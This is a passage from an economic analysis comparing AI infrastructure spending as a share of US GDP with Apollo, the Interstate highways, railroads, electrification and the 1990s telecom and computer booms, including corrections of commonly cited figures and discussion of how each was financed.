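| NASA's statement to Congress in 1973 | $25.4 billion |
| Direct costs plus facilities, salaries and overhead | $25.8 billion |
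| The same, plus the Gemini flights and robotic Moon probes | $28.0 billion |
| Everything NASA did | $49.4 billion |

Casey Dreier, of the space advocacy group The Planetary Society, worked out why estimates of Apollo's cost differ. NASA kept separate accounts for research and development, construction, and administration, and most of the surviving detail comes from the first, which paid for spacecraft and rockets. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, Dreier (2019) went back to NASA's budget submissions for every year and added the launch sites, space centres and staff that Apollo depended on. A good reason to prefer his total of $25.8 billion is that it is within 2% of what NASA told Congress in 1973.

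The Congressional Research Service used the table that totals $19.4 billion. Dreier advises against using it because it omits all the indirect costs and nearly $1 billion of the direct ones. The table shows no spending on the Saturn I rocket before 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. It also counts money that the 1962 budget request included for tests but that NASA apparently never spent.

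It is still useful for timing because it gives a figure for every year. *Appendix H* of a NASA history lists the amounts for the peak years, and *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* reprints the series up to 1969.

| Fiscal year | Spending, older NASA table | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | $1 million in all | 0.00% |
| 1962 | $160 million | 0.03% |
| 1963 | $617 million | 0.10% |
| 1964 | $2.27 billion | 0.33% |
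| 1965 | $2.61 billion | 0.35% |
| 1966 | $2.97 billion | 0.36% |
| 1967 | $2.92 billion | 0.34% |
| 1968 | $2.56 billion | 0.27% |
| 1969 | $2.03 billion | 0.20% |
| 1970 | $1.69 billion | 0.16% |
| 1971 | $0.91 billion | 0.08% |
| 1972 | $0.60 billion | 0.05% |
| 1973 | $0.08 billion | 0.01% |

On this narrow count, Apollo spending peaked at 0.36% of GDP, or 0.38% if measured against GDP for the fiscal year, which ran from July 1965 to June 1966. Both round to the commonly cited 0.4%. Dreier's total is a third larger than the table's, so the full cost probably peaked at about 0.5%, assuming the costs missing from the table were spread over the years in the same way as the rest. NASA built many of its facilities before 1966, so the true peak may be slightly lower.

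For the average share, a spreadsheet by Dreier, *Project Apollo 1960*, gives a better starting point. It converts each year's full cost into the sum that would have taken the same share of GDP in 2020, and the total comes to $655 billion. GDP in 2020 was about $21 trillion, so Apollo cost 3.1% of one year's output, or 0.22% a year over fourteen years. The same 3.1% would be about $1 trillion now. Adjusting for aerospace prices gives only $309 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

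#### The 0.7% and 0.8% figures

Estimates of Apollo's size are often twice the Congressional Research Service's figure. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, correctly state that NASA received around 0.8% of GDP at Apollo's peak. But shortening this to "Apollo cost 0.8% of GDP" counts weather satellites, planetary probes and aircraft research as part of the Moon landing.

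NASA's spending peaked at $5.9 billion, according to lovemoney's *What NASA really costs the US government and how that has changed* (2022). That is 0.73% of GDP for calendar 1966 and 0.76% for the fiscal year, so 0.7% and 0.8% are the same quantity rounded differently. Tunguz lists "Apollo" at 0.7% and $59 billion in 2025 dollars. Lovemoney converts NASA's entire peak budget to $58.5 billion, so Tunguz's figure almost certainly covers all of NASA rather than Apollo alone.

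Apollo took 2.2% of federal outlays in its peak year and NASA as a whole took 4.4%, again a ratio of two. The gap looks smaller in the Congressional Research Service's comparison of Apollo's $3.0 billion with a NASA total of $4.5 billion, because that total covers only the research and development account.

#### A budget that peaked before the landing

Apollo's budget grew almost as abruptly as the Manhattan Project's. NASA first asked for $29.5 million for fiscal 1962, and Congress eventually approved $160 million, according to *Appendix 5* of an Apollo history. By fiscal 1964 the budget was fourteen times that amount. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that the number of contractors' employees working on the programme rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965.

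Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. This is normal for an engineering project, because designing and testing a new rocket costs more than flying it again. The landing, in July 1969, fell in fiscal 1970, when the budget was 43% below its peak. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts the cost up to the first landing at $290 billion in 2025 dollars. That is 94% of Apollo's full cost, or 86% if the total includes Gemini and the robotic probes.

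Apollo's political goal was to beat the Soviet Union. In April 1961, the month the Soviets put the first person in space, President Kennedy asked for a space programme with dramatic results "in which we could win". NASA could answer quickly because it had already done some cheap early studies of a Moon landing. Unlike the Manhattan Project, it then had to win public money from Congress every year. Its administrator, James Webb, spent much of his time building the political alliances that secured this funding.

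Apollo earned no revenue, so the main reason to fund it was gone once astronauts had landed on the Moon. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA stated that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no Apollo funding for the following year. Some of the earlier decline in Apollo spending followed the engineering schedule. But NASA's total budget also fell steeply after the mid-1960s, so Congress had evidently decided against another programme of the same size.

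### The Interstate highways

The Interstate Highway System was much slower to build than the other two projects. Congress gave it token funding from 1954, launched it in earnest with the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956, and was still authorising construction in 1991. Estimates of its cost kept rising. In the debates of 1955 and 1956, participants cited $27 billion over ten years. The Federal Highway Administration says they had lost sight of the limits of that estimate, which only partly allowed for extra routes in cities.

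The Federal Highway Administration's *Part III* lists the fifteen cost estimates for the Interstate highways that the agency and its predecessor sent to Congress. The estimated total rose from $37.6 billion in 1958 to $89.2 billion in 1975 and $128.9 billion in 1991. Higher prices for labour and materials accounted for 52% of the increase for which the agency gives reasons. Land accounted for another 10%, and changes to roadway design for 8.5%.

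These totals add up dollars from the 1950s and the 1980s as if they were worth the same, so dividing them by any single year's GDP doesn't make sense. The final cost is 29% of 1956 GDP but 2% of 1991 GDP. Dividing each year's spending by that year's GDP and adding the shares solves this problem.

*A Six Decade Long Run Average Cost Analysis* (2021) compiles yearly capital spending on the Interstates from federal tables. It assumes states paid their standard 10% share in every year before 1981.

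| Year | Federal and state capital spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $0.4 billion | 0.09% |
| 1958 | $1.9 billion | 0.39% |
| 1960 | $2.8 billion | 0.51% |
| 1961 | $2.0 billion | 0.35% |
| 1964 | $2.9 billion | 0.42% |
| 1967 | $3.3 billion | 0.38% |
| 1970 | $4.4 billion | 0.41% |
| 1973 | $4.4 billion | 0.31% |
| 1974 | $2.8 billion | 0.18% |
| 1979 | $3.6 billion | 0.14% |

Interstate highway spending peaked at 0.51% of national output in 1960. It averaged 0.38% from 1957 to 1973, when states built most of the network. The spending series adds up to $52 billion by the end of 1973, close to the $53 billion that states had committed according to the Federal Highway Administration's 1975 estimate.

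In the 1980s the series rises well above the agency's figures for finishing the system, so it appears to include the rebuilding of older stretches. Between the estimates of 1983 and 1991, commitments to construction grew by about $3.6 billion a year, less than 0.1% of GDP. The average share from 1957 to 1991 was about 0.25%. The yearly shares add up to roughly 9% of one year's GDP, or nearly $3 trillion today. Relative to GDP, the Interstates therefore cost about three times as much as Apollo, although the two programs had about the same peak-year share.

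#### The 1.6% and 2.0% figures

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Interstate spending averaged 1.6% of GDP between 1956 and 1973, but that figure must include much more than the Interstates. GDP over those eighteen years totaled about $14.3 trillion, and 1.6% of that is roughly $230 billion. The entire Interstate system cost $129 billion, and states spent more than half of that after 1973.

Tunguz's 2.0% for 1964 has the same problem. It implies spending of $13.7 billion, nearly five times the $2.9 billion that federal and state governments spent on building Interstates that year. Both figures most likely count spending on all roads by every level of government, including city streets, rural roads and probably maintenance. Using them for the Interstate programme makes it look four or five times as large as it was.

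#### A tax that nobody had to renew each year

President Eisenhower wanted the highways to pay for themselves without adding to the federal deficit. The 1956 Act created the Highway Trust Fund, which received the federal tax on fuel and other charges on motorists. The fund paid 90% of the cost of each Interstate project and could spend only what it took in.

The tax was three cents a gallon at first, then four cents from 1960 until 1982, a period in which consumer prices more than tripled. Money kept coming in because Americans drove much more. Traffic on the Interstates alone grew from 24 billion vehicle-miles in 1960 to 296 billion in 1980. But because the tax was a fixed amount per gallon, revenue didn't rise with construction costs or incomes, which helps to explain why the programme's share of GDP fell so far in the 1970s. Congress raised the tax to nine cents in 1983.

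The rule against deficits could also force sudden spending cuts. It probably caused the 28% drop in 1961, because the fund had committed money faster than drivers were paying it in.

Congress divided the Interstate money in a way that gave the programme wide support. Each state received a share in proportion to what it still needed to finish its own roads, so any state with unfinished roads had a reason to keep the programme going. Neither Apollo nor the Manhattan Project had a similar arrangement.

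The Interstate construction programme ended because states had built nearly all of the planned highways. In 1991, Congress authorised construction funding that the Act described as final, according to the Federal Highway Administration. That year's estimate put the remaining work at about $13 billion, 30% of it in Massachusetts. Fuel tax revenue continued to pay for other roads and repairs after the programme ended.

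### AI on the same measures

| Project | Cumulative cost at the time | Equal share of GDP today | Peak-year share | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $2.2 billion | $330 billion | 0.42% (1944) | 0.20% (1942–46) |
| Apollo, full cost | $25.8 billion | $1 trillion | about 0.5% (1966) | 0.22% (1960–73) |
| Interstate highways | $129 billion | nearly $3 trillion | 0.51% (1960) | 0.38% (1957–73) |

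(The $330 billion for the bomb is higher than the usual $290 billion because it includes 1946 and sets each year's spending against that year's smaller GDP.)

Of the three, the Interstates are the best match for the American AI buildout, since both are networks that many separate builders put up across one country. AI's 1.3% is two and a half times the Interstates' peak-year share and more than three times their average up to 1973. The 2.0% for all roads is more comparable to Furman's 2.5% for AI and computing, since both include routine spending. The AI and computing share is still larger, but by a smaller margin.

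Furman's figures are for a single quarter at an annual rate and the older figures are for full years, but this makes little difference. The bomb project's most expensive quarter, April to June 1944, came to about 0.46% of GDP, compared with 0.42% for the year.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are closer in size to one AI developer's computing bill than to the whole industry's spending. OpenAI's computing bill, at 0.15% of GDP, is about a third of the Manhattan Project's peak-year share and 30% of Apollo's. It is roughly 70% of either project's average share. If the bill tripled again in 2027, as it did in 2026, it would reach about 0.45% of GDP, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's share in 1944. No single AI developer yet spends on the scale of the Manhattan Project, though the industry as a whole spends far more.

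AI's share of GDP has also risen faster. The Manhattan Project's share rose by 0.25 percentage points between 1943 and 1944, Apollo's by about 0.23 points between 1963 and 1964, and the Interstates' by 0.3 points between 1957 and 1958. If Epoch AI's estimate grew in line with the largest companies' capex, AI's share rose by about 0.4 points in half a year, between the first and third quarters of 2026. In percentage terms, AI has grown much more slowly than the Manhattan Project did, but from a far larger base.

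Of the three projects, the highways were also funded most like AI, because their users paid for them. But drivers paid fuel tax on every road from the start, and the trust fund spent the money after collecting it. AI companies build first, increasingly with borrowed money, and expect customers to pay later. Some roads were delayed when fuel tax revenue fell short. If AI revenue fell short, companies would still have debts on data centres they had already built.

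As a share of GDP, American AI investment at its pace in the third quarter of 2026 would equal the total cost of the Manhattan Project in about nine months. It would match Apollo in under two and a half years and the Interstates, which took more than three decades to build, in about seven years.

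## Did the railroads take a larger share of the economy than AI?

American railroads took a larger share of GDP than AI does now, unlike the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Interstates, but the gap is smaller than the popular figures suggest. From 1870 to 1890, railroad spending took up between 2.2% and 3% of GDP in an average year, and probably 4% to 5.5% in the busiest years. Furman puts AI spending at 2.5% of GDP in total, and 1.3% above trend. Spending on British railways reached 7.3% of GDP in 1847.

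The American numbers are rough. Published figures for the peak run from 6% to 20%, and the higher ones don't hold up.

### Who worked out the American figures

Fishlow (1966), in *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910*, points out that no official figures exist for American railroad investment in any part of that period, when most of the network was built. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, began recording capital expenditure only in 1912.

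The economist Melville Ulmer estimated the railroads' yearly additions to capital from 1870 onward. He took the additions that railroads had reported in certain states and years, scaled them up to the whole country, and used the growth of track to fill in the missing years. His capital figures cover all the railroads' physical property, including equipment (Ulmer 1954, *Long-Term Trends*).

Fishlow thought Ulmer's series was too low. When a nineteenth-century railroad replaced a locomotive, it normally charged the new one to that year's running costs, so the purchase never appeared in the capital accounts that Ulmer used. Ulmer's capital stock also grew by only 167% between 1870 and 1910, after allowing for prices and wear, while the length of the network grew by about 400%. Even without deducting wear, the calculation most favourable to Ulmer, Fishlow found that the stock grew by only 321%.

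Hyperscalers count replacement servers as capex, so AI's share of the economy will look too large beside a railroad share based on the old accounting, which left out replacements.

The GDP figures also have problems. Robert Gallman, whose estimates of nineteenth-century output underlie much later work, considered his yearly figures unsuitable for studying booms and slumps. Shares of GDP averaged over a decade or two are much more reliable than the share for any one year.

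### The averages: 2.2% to 3%

Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft put railroad investment at 2.4% of GDP for 1865–1890, without citing a source. The September draft puts it at 2.24% for 1870–1890. In October, Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that the paper's historical figures were compiled in different ways, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

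Dropping the late 1860s should have raised the average, because railroads built less then than they did later. The lower figure therefore probably comes from a change in what the paper counts. That figure also can't be Ulmer's total divided by GDP, because Ulmer included equipment. If locomotives and cars cost about a fifth as much as everything else, adding them would raise the figure from 2.24% to 2.7%.

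Railroad securities offer a rough check. The total of railroad stocks and bonds rose from $1.8 billion in 1860 to $10.6 billion in 1897, according to From Poverty to Progress' *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI*. Over the same years the network grew from about 31,000 miles to 184,000, so companies issued roughly $57,500 of securities for every mile they added. Between 1870 and 1890 they added about 111,000 miles, while GDP, on modern reconstructions, came to some $214 billion in all:

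$$\frac{111{,}000 \text{ miles} \times \$57{,}500}{\$214 \text{ billion}} \approx 3.0\%$$

This estimate is probably a little high. Promoters often issued shares for much less than their face value, so the face value of the securities overstates the cash spent on building. But the method also leaves out whatever the railroads paid for from their earnings. An average of 2.2% to 3% seems fair, and both of Van Nieuwerburgh's figures are within that range, near the bottom.

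### The peak: 6%, 9% or 20%?

The most frequently repeated figure for railroad spending is 6% of GDP, which Tunguz gives for 1870. GDP that year was about $7.8 billion, so 6% would be about $470 million. That is a large claim, because Fishlow estimates that the railroads' entire receipts in 1870, from passengers, freight and mail, were $388 million. The comparison doesn't rule out 6%, since builders can spend more than their industry earns if investors keep lending.

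Tunguz's dollar figure doesn't match his percentage either. He converts the peak to $18 billion in 2025 dollars. Consumer prices have risen about 25-fold since 1870, so the peak would have been around $720 million then, or 9% of GDP. The railroad peak in the chart Paul Graham shared was also about 9%, though this could be a coincidence.

Railroads built about 6,000 miles of line in 1870, but some 7,400 in 1871, 11,600 in 1882 and nearly 13,000 in 1887. At $57,500 a mile, investment was 4.5% of GDP in 1870 and about 5.5% in each of the other three years. But this calculation exaggerates the peaks, because it treats all spending as if it went on new lines. Railroads also laid second tracks, enlarged stations and bought locomotives for existing lines. If between a quarter and a half of the money went steadily on such things, investment in the peak years was 4.2% to 4.9% of GDP.

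A peak of 6% of the economy in 1871, when prices were higher than in the 1880s, is therefore at the very top of the plausible range. A peak of 9% would have required about $95,000 per new mile, which is hard to believe because so many of the lines crossed empty prairie.

Paul Kedrosky's comparison has a similar problem. The passage Willison quotes puts AI capex at about 2% of GDP in 2025 and at 20% of the railroads' peak, which implies that railroad spending peaked at 10% of GDP. But the 2% includes a multiplier, an allowance for the further activity that the spending sets off. If the spending itself was 1.2% of GDP, the implied railroad peak is the familiar 6%.

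From Poverty to Progress goes higher, to between 10% and 20% of GDP in peak years. This seems to mix up GDP with total investment. The two shares are related by the investment rate, the part of GDP that a country puts into new capital of every kind:

$$\frac{\text{railroads}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{\text{railroads}}{\text{all investment}} \times \frac{\text{all investment}}{\text{GDP}}$$

Gallman's work suggests that Americans invested roughly a fifth of their output after the Civil War. If railroads took 10% to 20% of all investment, they took 2% to 4% of GDP, which fits the other evidence well. Railroads could have taken 20% of GDP only if Americans had built no houses, barns or factories.

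| Claim | Who makes it | What it measures | How it holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24%, 1870–1890 | Van Nieuwerburgh, September | Average share, without rolling stock | Credible, somewhat low |
| 2.4%, 1865–1890 | Van Nieuwerburgh, March | Average share | Credible |
| 6%, 1870 | Tunguz | Peak-year share | Too high for 1870, just possible for 1871 |
| 9% | Chart shared by Graham | Peak-year share | Too high |
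| 10–20% | From Poverty to Progress | Apparently a share of all investment | Wrong as a share of GDP |

People also confuse the railroads' peak share of GDP with their average share. A Columbia Business School article about Van Nieuwerburgh's work describes the 2.8% of GDP then projected for AI as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak", but the paper compares it with the railroads' average. Even the later projection of 3.63% is below the railroads' likely peak, though above their average.

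### Britain in the 1840s

The British record is much better. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives railway investment, total investment and GDP for every year from 1830 to 1860. This period includes the Railway Mania, when thousands of Britons bought shares in new railway companies. The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Share of all investment |
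|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 17% |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 28% |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 43% |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 50% |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 47% |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 41% |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 28% |
| 1851 | £9.9 million | 1.8% | 22% |

The peak-year share of 7.3% would be $2.4 trillion in today's American economy, three times what the five hyperscalers are spending worldwide. The share averaged 4.5% over 1845–1850. Both shares are also modern reconstructions, and Odlyzko notes that people at the time had almost none of the underlying numbers except the tax receipts.

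Odlyzko's series also corrects Aschenbrenner's 40% of GDP for 1841 to 1850. Adding up the yearly shares gives 32%, or 3.2% a year.

Half of all British investment in 1847 went into railways. Other investment still grew, from £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847, partly because prices rose and the mid-1840s were prosperous years.

Spending also lagged well behind speculation. Parliament had to approve each line, because a railway company needed the legal power to force landowners to sell. It approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, but spending didn't peak until 1847, when speculation was already cooling. In 1850 Parliament approved just eight miles, yet companies invested as much as they had in 1845. Odlyzko explains that they had already spent so much that finishing the lines for a small return seemed better than abandoning them for none.

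Railway shareholders did badly. Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York and North Midland Railway that were issued at £50 and once reached £120, but had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849. The railways were busy, but revenue per mile fell 27% between 1845 and 1848 as new lines opened faster than traffic grew.

An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, ended differently. It peaked at 2.1% of GDP in 1838, within the range of today's AI estimates. Its first speculative phase collapsed too, but several lines did well once they opened. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) describes the boom as huge and wildly speculative, but says it made money for its investors.

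### How private investors paid for it

British railways raised practically all their capital from private individuals, including Darwin, John Stuart Mill, the Brontë sisters and many people who had never owned shares before. An investor put down a deposit on each share and paid the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. This made shares easy to buy, but shareholders still owed the remaining calls after share prices began to fall, which helps to explain why spending held up for years afterwards.

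American railroads depended more on bonds and foreign investors. A line across thinly settled country would have little traffic at first, so its promoters sold bonds that promised fixed interest and were secured by the track and land. Much of this money came from Europe, where savings were more plentiful. Promoters often kept the shares, which cost them little and would be valuable if the line succeeded.

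From 1850 to 1871 Congress also gave railroads about 130 million acres of public land, roughly 7% of the 48 contiguous states, which they could sell to settlers or use as collateral for loans. Under the Pacific Railway Acts of 1862 and 1864, it lent government bonds to the companies building the first line to the Pacific and its branches, at $16,000 a mile on flat ground and up to $48,000 in the mountains. These loans came to about $65 million, less than 1% of one year's GDP.

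Public aid mattered a great deal to the transcontinental lines, which could hardly have sold bonds based on traffic that didn't yet exist. But lines with federal land grants made up less than a tenth of the mileage the country eventually built. States and towns also bought railroad securities, especially before the Civil War. Even so, private investors provided most of the money, and public aid mainly affected which risky lines they would fund.

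### The Panic of 1873

The American boom stopped in 1873, when the money to keep building ran out. Jay Cooke, a banker known for selling government bonds during the Civil War, had agreed to finance the Northern Pacific, a railroad planned from the Great Lakes to the Pacific coast. Congress had given the company a vast land grant but no loan, so Cooke had to raise the money.

The timing was poor because France and Prussia went to war in 1870, and two years of turmoil in European markets followed, according to Fortune (2026), which draws on the historian Liaquat Ahamed's work. Political scandals had also damaged the reputation of American railroads, and barely 100 of about 350 companies were paying dividends. The Rothschilds, who ran the largest bank in the world, would underwrite American railroad bonds only if the US government guaranteed them, which Congress would never have agreed to.

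Cooke turned to small American investors, but they bought too few of the bonds, so his bank advanced its own money to keep construction going. The bank failed on 18 September 1873. Other banks and brokers failed with it, the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and railroads could no longer sell the new bonds they had counted on to finish their lines or pay interest on old ones. More than 100 railroads went bankrupt, and a five-year depression followed (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*).

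| Year | New railroad line (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 1871 | 7,400 miles |
| 1873 | 4,100 miles |
| 1875 | 1,700 miles |
| 1879 | 4,800 miles |
| 1881 | 9,800 miles |
| 1882 | 11,600 miles |

Construction fell by 77% from 1871 to 1875. Part of the fall came before the panic, as European money became scarce. Construction stayed low for most of the decade and didn't pass its old peak until 1881. The Northern Pacific's track reached Bismarck, in what is now North Dakota, in 1873, but the company laid almost no more of its main line until 1879 and finished it in 1883.

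Investment probably fell somewhat less than mileage, because companies that stopped building new lines still bought equipment for old ones. British railway investment also fell by 77%, between 1847 and 1851, but in 1860 investment there was still less than a third of its peak. *Long Cycles* (Ulmer 1954) describes American railroad investment as proceeding "in towering waves", which a twenty-year average hides. The years averaged in the 2.24% figure include two record booms and one near-stoppage.

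According to Fishlow's figures, American freight traffic nearly tripled between 1870 and 1880, despite the depression that decade, and by 1890 it was almost seven times its 1870 level. But the price of moving a ton of freight one mile fell from 2.18 cents to 0.92 cents over those twenty years. Freight revenue therefore less than tripled, and an investor who correctly predicted the growth in traffic in 1870 could still have lost money.

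### How far the precedent helps AI

The railroads are good evidence that private investors can put several percent of a country's output into one technology for years. Spending on British railways exceeded 4% of GDP for four years running, and spending on American railroads averaged 2% to 3% for two decades. AI spending of 2.5% of GDP, or even the 3.63% that Van Nieuwerburgh projects, would be within the range that private investors have funded before.

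Investors before 1873 didn't know that the railroad buildout they were funding would take twenty years and involve a wave of bankruptcies. Much of the money came from people who expected quick profits and didn't get them. The railroads' high average share of the economy depended on new lenders in the 1880s, after the earlier ones had lost their savings.

Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* points out that track and rolling stock last for decades. A bankrupt railroad was therefore still usable, and its creditors could take it over, write down its debts and wait for traffic to grow. A data centre's building and power supply might survive a similar wait, but most of its chips would be out of date before the end of an eight-year slump like the one after 1871.

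Public help is a weaker objection than it first appears. Congress gave American railroads land and credit, but the British boom was larger relative to GDP and received almost no public money. Both countries did give builders the legal power to take land for their routes, and no long railway could have been built without it.

The hardest difference to measure is how much of the economy was available for investment. In 1847 the British government's taxes came to less than 10% of GDP. Odlyzko puts American taxes in 2009, across all levels of government, at about a third of GDP. A Victorian with money to invest therefore kept far more of it than an American does now. But most Victorians had very little, and a poor country has to spend much of its output on food. Odlyzko therefore also compares the Mania with tax revenue, which he treats as a rough guide to what people could spare. Railway investment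 in 1847 equalled about three-quarters of all national taxes. By that standard, the British effort was even greater than 7.3% of GDP suggests, and AI is further from matching it.

The same share of GDP probably puts more strain on builders and manufacturers now than it did in the railroad age. Most of what Americans produced in 1870 was food, other goods and buildings, while most of GDP now is services such as health care, education and finance. Suppose physical products were two-thirds of output then and are one-third now. A boom that took 5% of GDP would have used 7.5% of the country's physical output in 1870, but would use 15% today. The United States eases the strain by importing many of its servers, but it can't import electricians or finished power lines.

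## How does AI compare with electrification and the telecom boom of the 1990s?

AI investment is a larger share of GDP than investment in electrification or telecoms was at its peak. American power companies' investment peaked at just under 1% of GDP in 1924, and phone companies' at about 1.2% in 2000. Investment in data centres, computers and communications equipment is now 2.5% of GDP. But the 1990s boom in computers and software was much bigger than the telecom boom, and it added more to national investment than AI has so far.

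### Electrification

The simplest measure of electrification is what power companies, private and public, spent on generating stations, lines and other equipment.

| Year | Power companies' investment | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | $105 million | 0.36% |
| 1912 | $270 million | 0.72% |
| 1918 | $130 million | 0.17% |
| 1924 | $830 million | 0.95% |
| 1929 | $750 million | 0.72% |
| 1930 | $800 million | 0.87% |
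| 1933 | $160 million | 0.28% |

This spending by power companies averaged about 0.5% of GDP from 1905 to 1925, and 0.7% in the 1920s. Van Nieuwerburgh's average for 1905–1925 is 1.1%, which must cover more than power companies. It could include electric plant owned by factories, streetcar lines and other users, who still held more than two-fifths of the country's total in 1905. It could also include streetcar companies' investment, which *Variations in Secular Patterns* (Ulmer, 1960) puts at $286 million a year in the 1900s, compared with $239 million for power companies, both in 1929 prices. Adding streetcars raises the 1905–1925 average to about 0.8% of GDP, and adding telephones as well brings it to 1.0%.

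AIgazine's *AI Buildout Set to Match America's Biggest Infrastructure Booms* repeats Melius Research's much higher figure of 4% of GDP for electrification in the 1920s. That would have been about $3.5 billion in 1924, four times what power companies spent. Even including spending on streetcars and telephones, the share that year was only about 1.6%.

Power companies raised most of this money from outside investors. Ulmer (1960), in *The Evolution of Financial Structures*, found that new stocks and bonds supplied 83% of their funds up to 1912 and 77% from 1913 to 1922, while retained profits supplied about 5%. The hyperscalers, by contrast, have historically paid for investment out of their own cash flow and carried less debt than other firms, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements.

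Power companies also came to rely more on debt as they grew. They raised more from stocks than from bonds before 1913, and more from bonds in the following decade. By the mid-1920s, gas and electric companies got about 51% of their capital from bonds, according to *The sources of public utility capital*.

Many investors lost money on the borrowing. Samuel Insull's group of power companies collapsed in 1932, costing investors more than $2 billion, according to Princeton CITP. The generating stations kept running under new owners. Private power companies cut their investment by 83% between 1930 and 1933, though the Depression would have forced deep cuts anyway.

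### Why factories took forty years to benefit

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 electricity showed little sign of making businesses more efficient. The economic historian Paul David set out to explain this delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which History News Network summarises.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts connected to every machine. Owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep the shafts short, and all the belts ran at the same speed. At first, most owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but left the work organised as before.

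The large gains from electrification came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then build single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces this change from 1880 to 1930 and finds that it let manufacturers produce more from the same labour and capital, a gain that mattered more than the energy saved.

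But it required a new factory, and David argues that the delay occurred because scrapping a working steam- or water-powered plant didn't pay. Electric lighting and motors reached half of their potential users only in the 1920s, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation for the productivity surge that followed, and compare American factories with British ones, which had access to the same technology.

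If businesses reorganise around AI as slowly as factories did around electric motors, companies will have replaced the chips in today's data centres several times before most of the benefit arrives. Early power companies faced a milder version of this problem. Before 1900, their equipment lasted only about 17 years, partly because better designs kept appearing, so a station built in 1885 had probably been scrapped long before most factories had motors. The companies could survive the wait because they also sold power for lighting and streetcars. AI companies also have paying customers, but they are investing a far larger share of GDP than the power companies did.

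### The telecom boom

In the late 1990s, phone companies and many new competitors built networks for the internet. They laid fibre-optic cable, which carries data as pulses of light, between cities and under the oceans, and bought the lasers and switches to run it. Telecom service companies' capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or from 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

The peak matches the 1.2% that the economist Torsten Slok gives for 2000. Other published peaks range from 1.0% to 1.5%, depending on which companies and equipment they include. The average share is also uncertain. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated it at 0.8% for 1996–2003 in a March 2026 draft and at 1.1% in a later draft. An average of 1.1% would mean spending stayed close to its peak for eight years, which is hard to reconcile with a bust in the middle of that period, unless the later draft counts more kinds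 of equipment.

The builders expected far too much traffic. A popular claim was that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold each year, but it was roughly doubling every year. At the claimed rate, traffic would have grown about 2,000-fold in three years, rather than about eightfold. Engineers were also learning to send many colours of light down one strand of fibre, each carrying its own data, so the networks needed fewer strands to carry the same traffic. Many companies also built along the same routes, each hoping to win a large share of the market.

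By 2002, only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use. That figure overstates how much money telecom companies wasted. Most of the cost of a cable route comes from digging the trench and getting permission to dig it, so companies put in many spare strands while the ground was open. They didn't have to buy lasers for a strand until they needed it. A route with 3% of its strands in use might have had a reasonable amount of business.

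Telecom companies didn't earn enough to pay the interest on their debt, which was about $1 trillion at the time of the crash, or nearly a tenth of a year's GDP. Twenty-three of them went bankrupt, and WorldCom's failure in 2002 was the largest American bankruptcy up to then. Lenders who had expected fixed interest recovered what they could, and survivors such as Level 3 bought failed competitors' networks. Much of the fibre is still in use. It carried the growing traffic from streaming and cloud computing, but most of the profit from those services went to companies that hadn't paid for the cables.

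The economic damage after the 1990s technology boom in the United States can look mild or severe, depending on the comparison. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) describes the recession that followed as the mildest since the Second World War. Aldasoro and colleagues compared growth during six past investment booms in four countries with growth in the year after each, and found that it slowed most after this one. Both can be right, because the American economy had been growing unusually fast, so growth could slow a great deal without output shrinking much.

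### Computers, software and housing

Phone companies were only one part of the 1990s technology boom, as businesses of every kind were also buying computers and software. In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, Justin Fox calculates that total investment in software and information-processing equipment peaked at 4.6% of GDP at the end of 2000, almost four times the telecom figure. In the second quarter of 2025 it was 4.4%, still slightly below that record.

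Aldasoro and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about almost the same date, putting technology investment in mid-2025 at 5% of GDP, above the peak in 2000. The estimates differ almost entirely because theirs includes the construction of data centres, at a little over 0.1% of GDP, and of factories for chips and electronics, at about 0.5%. Adding these to Fox's 4.4% gives 5%.

In *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, the historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026) calls the railroad boom of the 1870s the last time private capital flooded into a new infrastructure technology at 2% to 3% of GDP. Whether this is correct also depends on the definition of infrastructure. It is correct if the only later candidates are power and phone companies, but not if the computers and software of the 1990s count.

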